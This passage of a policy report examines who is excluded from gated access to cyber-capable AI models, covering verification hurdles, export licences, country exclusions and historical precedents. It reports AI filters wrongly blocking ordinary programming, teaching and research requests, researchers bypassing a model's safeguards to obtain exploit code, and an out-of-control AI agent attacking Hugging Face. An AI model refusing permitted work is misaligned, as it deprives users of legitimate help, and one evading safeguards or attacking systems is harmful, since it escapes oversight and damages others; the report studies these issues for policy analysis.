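Individuals cannot apply for the offensive tiers at either company, although OpenAI says a few may have access to Daybreak Red as an exception. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 also excludes teenage hobbyists, as many security professionals once were.

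Bug bounty hunters probably lose the most. YesWeHack, a platform that connects hunters with companies, found in its 2026 report that 91% of hunters use AI tools. Bounty programmes generally pay more when the hunter shows what an intruder could do with a flaw, but Defense Access does not cover writing the exploit, so a hunter limited to that tier may earn less for the same flaw.

A lone bug hunter might qualify by setting up a company. Most of the accepted proofs assume a team, since the small-firm rule requires two certified testers and an old flyer from FIRST describes members as teams of at least two people. But one accepted proof, a single CVE credit in the company's name, has no minimum headcount. The hunter could incorporate, get the next flaw credited to the company, and then apply. Even if Anthropic approved the application, the hunter would have taken on accounts, taxes and company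 filings to do the same work as before.

### Missing evidence

Other people belong to an eligible category but cannot prove it. In the thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* on OpenAI's user forum, a Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there describes trying to verify with an Estonian residence permit. The applicant had already bought the security key, but the identity check kept rejecting photographs of the card, whether taken in daylight or indoors.

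Trying the other provider may not help, because both use Persona for identity checks. A fault or gap at Persona can block an applicant at both companies, even though they decide separately. Anthropic lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards as examples of acceptable documents, and does not mention residence permits.

Several others in the thread had valid documents but still failed verification. One lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed, resubscribed as instructed, and then failed verification with the same ID. Another wanted to prepare for a professional exam in AI security. A third was paying £90 a month for a service that kept flagging their checks of an internal codebase.

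In a separate thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check and then failing OpenAI's own review. A colleague on the same team had been given access. An OpenAI representative replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI has since relaxed that rule for some applicants.

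People who get in without trouble rarely start a forum thread, so we can't tell from these complaints how often verification fails. They do show that honest applicants fail for reasons unrelated to risk. Having a second provider helped several of the posters, who had moved to Claude, where Anthropic approved them. The researcher in the second thread had already passed Anthropic's check instantly.

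Reputation is also hard to use as evidence. Anthropic reviews applications faster when the name on the evidence matches the person or organisation applying, and it usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile. Many bug hunters publish under pseudonyms, so their best proof of skill may not carry their legal name.

### Delay, data and the fear of a ban

Some people who could qualify never apply. There is little record of them, and approval rates exclude them. A provider that admits 95% of applicants may still reach only a small part of the people its programme is for.

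In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude had begun to block vulnerability researchers mid-task, and that nobody knew how long Anthropic took to answer exemption requests. However, AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice that was blocked while studying malicious code that steals login tokens, got approval 3 hours and 27 minutes after applying. If Anthropic meets its two-day target for Defense Access, delay should deter few individuals, but it still burdens small firms in the Red Team backlog.

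Even a two-day wait is too long in an emergency. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, the safeguards on American models hindered the company's defence, so it used a Chinese model instead (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The attacker was an OpenAI agent that had gone out of control. Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. A two-person firm would probably not get attention so quickly. Łukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Aaj TV that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage".

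Data retention deters people less visibly. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open ones, partly because they can run an open model on their own machines. This is weak evidence about retention in particular, since the researchers were also tired of refusals. Consultants have a firmer reason to stay away, because retention conflicts with client confidentiality.

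Fear of punishment also deters users. The OpenAI user who was checking an internal codebase had become afraid to ask any security questions in case OpenAI closed the account. Individual subscribers usually have no manager or account representative to ask what is allowed, as someone with a company account does.

### Filters on ordinary work

Filters also stop people who never wanted a restricted capability. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, the software most programmers use to track changes. The filter blocked the request. Tim Becker, a vulnerability researcher quoted by PiunikaWeb, found that after one flagged message, even a harmless follow-up in the same conversation could fail, so the work had to start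 again.

Wrongful blocks reportedly affect students too. SC Media counted more than 30 complaints about them in Claude Code in April, some over material for cybersecurity lessons and others from users whose approved exemptions did not work through the API. In biology, Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to the weaker Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. Students still get answers to such questions, and the weaker model can explain mitochondria well. The harm is greater for a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, who found the filter triggered at the start of nearly every new session, once on the word "Hello".

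Software teams outside the security industry have run into the same problem. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's requests to scan a program called OpenWorker for security flaws.

Thirty complaints is a tiny number beside Claude's millions of users, and most people who hit a filter rephrase or give up rather than complain. Only the provider can measure the error rate, by checking a random sample of blocked requests by hand. The burden also depends on how easily a user can get verified to avoid the filter. A bank's security team applies once and its administrator adds the staff, while a programmer who asks one security question a month has little reason to complete an identity check.

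### What earlier gates did to small users

Individual complaints can't show how many people an access requirement deters, but older rules have left better records. The clearest concern buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat addiction to other opioids. Under a law passed in 2000, American doctors needed a special waiver to prescribe it for addiction, although they could prescribe oxycodone with only their ordinary DEA registration. To get the waiver, they had to complete eight hours of training, notify the government and accept a cap on patients, initially 30.

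The formula for testers also applies to doctors. Eight hours of training comes to four hours per patient for a doctor with two patients with opioid use disorder, and under five minutes per patient for a doctor with 100. *Geographic and Specialty Distribution of US Physicians Trained to Treat Opioid Use Disorder* (Rosenblatt, Andrilla and colleagues, 2015) found that 16% of psychiatrists had the waiver but only 3% of primary care doctors, who provide most medical care in rural areas. In 2018, 40% of American counties still had no provider with a waiver, according to the health department's inspector general.

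In 2021 the United States stopped requiring training for clinicians who prescribed buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction, to up to 30 patients. Congress abolished the prescribing waiver altogether at the end of 2022. Chua and colleagues (2024), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that more clinicians prescribed the drug in the following year, but that the number of patients receiving it hardly changed. The waiver had evidently kept some doctors from prescribing, but it was not the main barrier to treatment, since some pharmacies were reluctant to stock the drug and many doctors did not want to treat addiction. An AI provider that simplifies its application should therefore expect more members at once, but not necessarily much more security work.

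Research on dangerous pathogens gives a more reassuring result. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories had to register, and researchers had to pass a government background check. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a control.

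The number of papers rose, new authors kept entering the field, and research did not concentrate in a few gatekeeping institutions, though many had expected it to. But authors left the field faster than those in the control group, and research spending per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold.

This finding is hard to apply to AI restrictions because the government greatly increased biodefence funding in the same years. Laboratories could pay for secure rooms and paperwork out of larger grants, and some of the extra cost per paper may reflect the increase in funding itself. The study suggests that institutions can survive strict screening if someone pays for it, but it can't show what happens to people without an institution, because hardly anyone studied live Ebola virus at home before 2002.

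The third precedent did involve independent researchers. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added tools for creating and operating "intrusion software" to its control list to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a version so broad that security researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker. The department received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile, and never put that version into force.

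In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Japan, citing the difficulty of obtaining export licences in time. Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left some exploits out of a published dissertation, partly because of the export rules and partly because of the university's ethics policy. Willcox may have been more cautious than the law required, since the controls generally exempt published research. Someone without a lawyer has to guess what the rules allow, so it is safer to do less than they permit.

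The member countries agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. The American rule, with its exception for authorised cybersecurity work, took effect in March 2022. Nobody measured how much research the dispute prevented, so the case supports only the conclusion that a broad rule deterred people before anyone enforced it. The solution exempted certain activities for everyone, including people with no employer or certificate.

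### Who benefits from the remedies

Both providers have tried to reduce these costs, and Anthropic has published the amounts it has spent.

| Remedy | Amount | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | The partners, about 50 at first |
| Donations in April | $4 million | $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation |
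| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers |
| OSS Scanner | Free scans | Open-source projects that opt in |
| Defense Access | Price of a paid plan | Verified individuals and organisations |

Security Boulevard (2026) presents the credits in the first row, worth up to $2 million per partner, alongside the donations. Most of these partners were among the world's richest companies. Giving them credits made sense if the aim was to fix widely used software quickly, but it did not lower the cost of entry for those least able to pay.

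The $35 million fund goes to organisations, and Anthropic said it would begin with a small number of large pilot grants. An independent maintainer could benefit if one of those organisations chose to help, but a bug hunter or a student could not apply. At Mythos 5.2 prices, the fund would buy about 17,500 of the $2,000 reviews in the earlier price comparison. However, open-source projects are shorter of people than of scans, and model credits do not pay wages. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000. If each of the remaining 23,000 takes two hours to check, the backlog would occupy about 25 people for a year.

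OSS Scanner moves some of that work to the maintainers. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that projects that opt in receive reports no human has reviewed. A project with paid staff can sort through them, but a volunteer with two free evenings a week may find that the free service takes more time than it saves. The curl maintainers rejected more than half their published reports, which suggests how much sorting there can be.

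Academic researchers need enough access to check what providers claim. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in June that it was hard to judge Mythos without more hands-on testing, according to The Next Web. Universities can now apply to Anthropic's programme as organisations, and government testers have published their own measurements. But the programme admits people to do security work, and its application form, written by the company under study, is poorly suited to researchers who want to test whether the restrictions are justified. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called in April for independent audits and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Funding would remove F for these researchers, as federal grants did for the anthrax laboratories.

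### Can small users rely on approved products?

A defender of strict gates can answer that most small users need safe software, not the model itself. An approved product can provide that without an identity check, a certificate or any skill in directing an AI, and with less risk of misuse than direct access. On this view, the number of individuals without direct access is no better a measure of harm than the number of patients without a DEA registration.

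A small company that wants its own code checked can use OpenAI's Daybreak plugin, which scans and patches code and does not appear to need the approval that Blue and Red require. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Security, reaches fewer small users because it is limited to Enterprise customers, although partners may sell tools built on the same model.

For open-source maintainers, the cost of entry depends on who checks the results. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects. A maintainer who receives about 16 reliable reports is probably better off than one with access to the strongest model and no time to use it. But the pilot covered only six projects, and the checking that made the reports useful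 also makes the service hard to expand.

For people who examine other people's software, a constrained product is a poor substitute for direct access to the model. Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, so a bug hunter can't use it on a bounty target. Researchers studying how an attack works and students learning to carry it out need the intermediate steps that such a product hides. Small testing firms are in the worst position because their clients can buy the product themselves.

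## What happens to countries outside the gate

Location can exclude a whole country at once, including its government, banks and best testers, whereas certificate requirements, fees and failed identity checks exclude applicants one at a time. Countrywide exclusion has four causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Who decides | Example from 2026 | What would end the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
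| The provider does not serve the country | The provider | In April, Anthropic did not offer Claude in Mali or Sudan | The provider starts selling there |
| The provider chose partners elsewhere | The provider | In May, EU institutions had no access to Mythos Preview | The provider invites more partners or opens applications |
| The provider's home government forbids supply | That government | In June, the US required licences for any foreign person's use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government grants exemptions or withdraws the order |
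| Local users cannot meet or afford the conditions | Nobody in particular | A small firm needs certificates that cost several times the average local income | Money, training, or a service that someone else runs |

An excluded government should find out why it was excluded before complaining, because US officials can't add a country to Anthropic's sales list and Anthropic can't lift a licence order.

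Excluding a country also affects competition differently from excluding a firm. If no testing firm in Ghana has the gated model, none gains an advantage over the others, and they lose ground only to foreign firms that bid for the same clients. That loss also depends on wages. In the earlier invented example, the gated model saved 40 hours of work per test and cost $2,000 in usage fees, so it makes a test cheaper only where testers cost more than $50 an hour. A firm that pays $20 an hour would spend $2,000 to save $800.

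A security-testing firm in a country without access loses little on routine tests but more on work that only the strongest models do well, such as building exploits for a hardened browser. The restriction does more harm to the country's own defenders, who have to protect their systems with weaker tools than some attackers may have.

### Countries the providers do not serve

The World Bank classes 25 economies as low-income, meaning national income per person of $1,135 a year or less (ASPNR, *World Bank Low-Income and Lower-Middle-Income Countries*). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed 14 of them. The other 11 were Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Mali, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and Yemen, which together have more than 350 million people. In June, OpenAI offered its API in all 11 except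 North Korea and Syria.

American sanctions apply to both companies, so they can't explain why Anthropic stayed out of nine countries that OpenAI served. Anthropic may have judged the risks differently or not reached those markets yet. It does add countries to its list. Ethiopia was missing in April, but Claude was available there by May, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026).

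Neither company served China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or Belarus. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that Chinese firms were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, and it also bars companies controlled by owners in an unsupported region. Anthropic's stated reason was that governments there can compel a company to share data or help their intelligence services. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent can therefore be denied access even though Anthropic serves Singapore.

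Being on OpenAI's or Anthropic's list of supported countries guarantees only ordinary access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak everywhere it sells its API. Anthropic states no separate country limits for its Cyber Verification Program, but an organisation's legal environment can count against its application.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic sells Claude throughout the European Union, but in May 2026 the EU's institutions had no access to Mythos Preview. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, had held talks with Anthropic without result. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

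LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. Osborne said the company had also begun contacting member states. News of the offer broke on 11 May, about five weeks after Glasswing began. Rivalry between the two providers had thus quickly given Europe an alternative, though the Commission was still negotiating and OpenAI set the terms of the offer.

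Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. Those powers let officials examine a model to regulate it but do not entitle a Spanish hospital or a Polish grid operator to use one, so they address only a small part of what Europe lacked.

Some European officials doubted that the delay mattered much. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told Parliament that companies were successfully patching their systems with less sophisticated models already on the market. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, emphasized basic measures such as the NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for essential services. Only 21 of the 27 member states had written it into national law. A country that has not yet required its water companies to manage known risks would probably gain more from doing so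 than from a stronger tool for finding new flaws.

### What Glasswing's expansion changed

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries. It did not name them in the announcement. Business Today (2026) reported that India was among the countries, and 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the new partners included Samsung and NATO. The expansion therefore reached both American allies and at least one lower-middle-income country.

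Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration scarce access, but it favours multinationals and large countries. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants. Rwanda has about 14 million, so an attack on its power company could not affect that many people even if it cut off the whole country.

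Anthropic says most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, and many are suppliers whose code governments around the world rely on. Excluded countries benefit from these partners' patches without applying for access, as long as someone there installs the updates. The patches do not cover software written for one country, such as a national tax portal or a local bank's payment app, which no foreign partner has a reason to examine.

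### The licence order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

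The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

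Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. This evidence suggests the order kept foreign users from a capability they could get elsewhere, so its security benefit was probably small.

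Commerce reopened access in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | Open to the public again | Approved US organisations, with other partners still to follow |

In the letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Glasswing's international partners. American organisations thus had a head start even over foreign ones that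 Anthropic had already vetted.

Semafor reported that American officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. A firm in an allied country can therefore lose access because of its business ties to a third country.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol first to roughly 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI's restriction was also brief, since the company was selling Sol by August.

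Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to satisfy the government. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but users everywhere also have more harmless requests flagged during ordinary programming.

### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

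Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, found several weak points in the legal basis for requiring licences. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the power was missing. Officials had some basis for fearing Chinese or Russian misuse, but Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

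Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more willing to accept the legal basis. His argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) depends on what exactly the government controls. Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but not foreign customers. Controlling dangerous outputs is arguable, since an exploit may count as information needed to use a cyber weapon. A ban on all foreign use goes furthest, and officials could defend it only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

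One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Because Commerce lifted it within three weeks, a court may never decide whether it was lawful. The power to issue such orders therefore remains, with no agreed limits. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

### Buying from a supplier that a government can switch off

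The immediate damage abroad was probably modest. The models had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and general users had Fable back after 19 days. The lasting effect is on how foreign buyers judge the risk of relying on American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning or contractual remedy. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, thought the order exaggerated the threat but considered the new doubts about American suppliers justified. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

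Verified access could make a future order against foreign customers easier to impose. In June Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well as foreigners, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Since October, individual members of its verification programme have shown government identity documents, and organisations have given their registered addresses. If officials ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign members, it could come much closer to doing so without cutting off its American customers. Foreign buyers would then lose the protection they had in June, when American companies shared the outage and wanted it to end.

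The US government already helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, the top tier. A European aircraft maker that wanted to test its flight software at that level would need a review by the US government, even though its main rival is American. Nothing suggests that officials have favoured American applicants, but a European competition authority would have little power to check.

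Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to spread the risk. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling capacity with neighbours, developing talent, and keeping up basic security. They think few countries could realistically train their own leading models, because the cost has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power.

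Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against another order, since nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on some tests in November, which makes this a serious option. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that adopts them may face political pressure from the United States, and it still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

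### Africa and the conditions of use

At a conference in Addis Ababa in late June, Mikael Alemu Gorsky of the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel argued that Africa is outside the gate in every respect. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) claims that African countries cannot build the leading models, do not yet have the means to operate them, and cannot obtain the ones that matter most for security. Gorsky's description of Glasswing's members included no African government, company or university.

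The most useful evidence is the number of cybersecurity workers in each country. Gorsky cites 2023 estimates from ISC2, a professional association, which are its latest for individual countries. The last column shows each country's population divided by its estimated number of workers.

| Country | Cybersecurity professionals | Residents per professional |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 8,352 | About 27,000 |
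| South Africa | 57,269 | About 1,100 |
| United States | 482,985 | About 700 |

Africa has little AI investment or computing power. African AI start-ups raised about $14 million in five deals in the second quarter of 2025. That was 0.03% of the $47.3 billion invested worldwide, of which American companies took nearly $40 billion. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. Ethiopia can generate about 9,500 megawatts in total, slightly less than the 10,000 megawatts that OpenAI and its partners plan for their Stargate data centres.

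These figures support only part of the argument. Workforce ratios differ enormously within Africa, and South Africa's is much closer to the American ratio than to Nigeria's. A South African bank probably has the staff to use a gated model, so in June it lacked access mainly because Anthropic had not chosen it. Data-centre capacity matters for running an open-weight model locally, but much less for using Claude, because Anthropic's suppliers process customers' requests on their own machines.

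Gorsky also said that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could open the gate. That was a fair description of an invitation-only project, but it has been out of date since October. Organisations in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa can now apply to Anthropic under the same published rules as those in the United States, as can organisations in Uganda, Rwanda, Malawi and the other low-income countries on Anthropic's list.

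However, no organisation in a low-income country appears to have announced an approval by early December, and Anthropic does not publish approvals by country. If there are few, the conditions may be part of the reason. A subscription and security key like those of the OpenAI applicant described earlier cost about $1,300 in the first year, more than the average annual income in every low-income economy. A small testing firm that needed two certificates, at about $3,500, would spend at least three years' average income before it bought any usage. A large bank or telecoms operator in the same country could easily pay, so the conditions mostly exclude the independent researchers and young firms from which a local security industry would grow.

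Gorsky identifies African networks' reliance on Chinese equipment as another obstacle. Huawei built an estimated 70% of the continent's 4G networks. African governments chose it rationally, for its price, speed and financing. Anthropic's ownership rule would not exclude an African operator merely for using Huawei equipment. But the American complaint about the South Korean company shows that officials can object to links with China, so an operator that depends on Chinese suppliers cannot be sure whether they would object to it.

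Gorsky recommends that African countries join international arrangements for sharing threat information, adopt safety rules that European institutions have already written, and open negotiations with the model developers. These steps suit a short timetable, since Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Gorsky dates the start of Glasswing to autumn 2025, but Anthropic announced the project in April 2026 and made the forecast that June, so the six to twelve months have only just begun.

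### Encryption and satellites

Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare after the June order, doubt that American export rules can keep other countries from getting frontier AI. Two earlier American controls on dual-use technology provide a rough test of that view and a rough idea of what such controls cost the country that imposes them.

In the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, while American customers could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version in about eight days, using spare computers at research institutes.

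Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that US companies could not freely export. Brokat, a German firm, sold banks software that added it to the weakened American browsers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. In January 2000 the US government allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length, after a technical review. Ordinary foreign buyers had been excluded for about a decade, though those who knew where to find alternatives got strong encryption much sooner.

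A count of products doesn't measure sales, and American companies went on to dominate browsers and operating systems. Their foreign rivals won a niche that largely disappeared when the controls ended. Long afterward, in 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick browsers into using the weak export-grade keys, because many web servers had never stopped accepting them.

After American manufacturers helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. Exporters then needed arms licences even for sales to close allies. By the industry's own figures, the American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the mid-2000s.

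American controls on satellite parts were supposed to keep China from benefiting, but European manufacturers took advantage of them. The French-Italian company now called Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without the controlled parts so that customers could launch it on Chinese rockets. A Chinese operator ordered one, and China launched it in 2007.

There is disagreement about how much of the lost market share the rules caused. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut demand just after the change, and European manufacturers had been gaining market share with government support since before 1999. The small number of orders also exaggerates annual swings, because in a year with 20 orders, one order is five percentage points. American space companies surveyed by the Commerce Department and the Air Force blamed the controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales from 2003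 to 2006, but these companies wanted the rules relaxed.

Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in November 2014, more than 15 years after the transfer. Writing about export controls more broadly, Chad Bown (2020) of the Peterson Institute for International Economics argued that a badly balanced policy would fail to reduce security risks while costing the economy and damaging diplomatic relations.

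AI models resemble both satellites and encryption software. Training a leading model requires expensive facilities, as building a satellite does, which limits the number of possible substitutes. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy it almost for free, as they can with encryption software. Foreign substitutes for AI models appeared within months in 2026, while substitutes for satellites took years. Countries with their own engineers and computing power, such as France, India or South Korea, are likely to benefit most. They will probably be excluded from any particular model only briefly, and American providers will lose some of their business if they are excluded often.

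### Medical opioids

Morphine shows what happens to countries that lack those means. It is cheap, no patent protects it, and international law allows any country to import it for medical use. Yet the *Lancet* Commission on palliative care and pain relief found in 2017 that low-income countries received only 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of opioids (measured as morphine) distributed worldwide each year, or about 0.03%. The Commission estimated that meeting the unmet need would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices some rich countries paid.

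This exclusion persisted in 2021, when morphine consumption per person was about 63 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, according to the World Health Organization's *Left behind in pain* (2023).

Every country can lawfully buy morphine, and trade controls explain little of the difference in how much each one uses. Under a 1961 treaty, each government estimates its country's yearly need, and exporters may not ship more than that. Many governments submit low estimates because few of their clinicians prescribe opioids. Clinicians prescribe little because they lack training, fear causing addiction or face heavy penalties for mistakes. Pharmacies then have little reason to stock the drug, and small orders cost more per dose.

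Tramadol, a weaker opioid, became a substitute and one of the main painkillers in parts of Africa, but it was also widely abused there. It is not under international control, partly because officials feared that restrictions would cut off the poorest patients. The UN's drugs office reported in 2017 that yearly tramadol seizures in sub-Saharan Africa had risen from about 300 kilograms to more than three tonnes since 2013. Open-weight models could follow a similar path, since they need no application and criminals can download them as easily as defenders can.

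Uganda made more progress on morphine access than most low-income countries by changing who could handle the drug, without needing a new treaty or a larger quota. From 2004 it let specially trained nurses prescribe morphine, and a hospice made an inexpensive liquid form from imported powder.

The equivalent for a gated model would be to have a few trained people serve many organisations. Anthropic's approval for managed services already allows this. A South African testing firm with that approval could check a Malawian hospital's network, and the hospital would not need its own certificates or red team. The hospital would still need someone to install the patches, and Malawi has few people who can. Funding those posts would probably protect the hospital better than a place in any provider's tier.

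## Who profits from the gate

When a gate keeps some firms out, part of what they lose becomes income for others. In the earlier example, ten firms with access to a model charged $6,000 more per test than open entry would have allowed. People who earn this extra income have a reason to defend a restriction after the danger has passed, so an assessor should identify them.

### What people spend to win a privilege

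The American economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that tariffs and monopolies cause harm beyond the sales they prevent. Until the late 1960s, economists mostly measured only those lost sales and treated the higher price as a transfer from buyers to the seller, which left society no poorer overall. Tullock compared this transfer to theft. A thief who takes $100 only moves the money, but thieves also buy tools and owners buy locks, and that spending produces nothing. Companies likewise spend money to get a tariff, and their opponents spend money to stop them.

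Anne Krueger named this behaviour in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licences. When a government limits imports, licence holders can buy cheaply abroad and sell at a high price at home. Where officials allocated licences by factory size, a firm could gain by enlarging a factory that was already partly idle. Krueger estimated the rents from government restrictions at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's in 1968. A testing firm that buys a certificate only to qualify for a tier is rent-seeking on a small scale.

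Tullock later worked out how much rivals would spend. Suppose N equal firms compete for one place worth V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. A firm that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect V·x ÷ (x + Y) − x. It keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to the expected prize, which happens when V·Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1. Because the firms are equal, Y is (N − 1)·x, and so

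x = V(N − 1) ÷ N²

If ten firms compete for a place worth $1 million, each spends $90,000, for a total of $900,000. The winner profits, but the ten firms as a group gain only $100,000. Two firms would spend a total of $500,000, and a hundred would spend $990,000.

Applicants rarely value a place equally. If it is worth $3 million to one company and $1 million to another, then by the same reasoning the first spends $562,500, the second spends $187,500, and the first wins three times out of four. The contest therefore favours the company that expects to profit most, which may not be the one that would use the model most safely.

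How much of the spending to gain access is waste depends on what firms buy. Hiring consultants to improve an application benefits only the applicant, while better account security protects a firm's clients even if the firm is denied access.

### When the number of places is open

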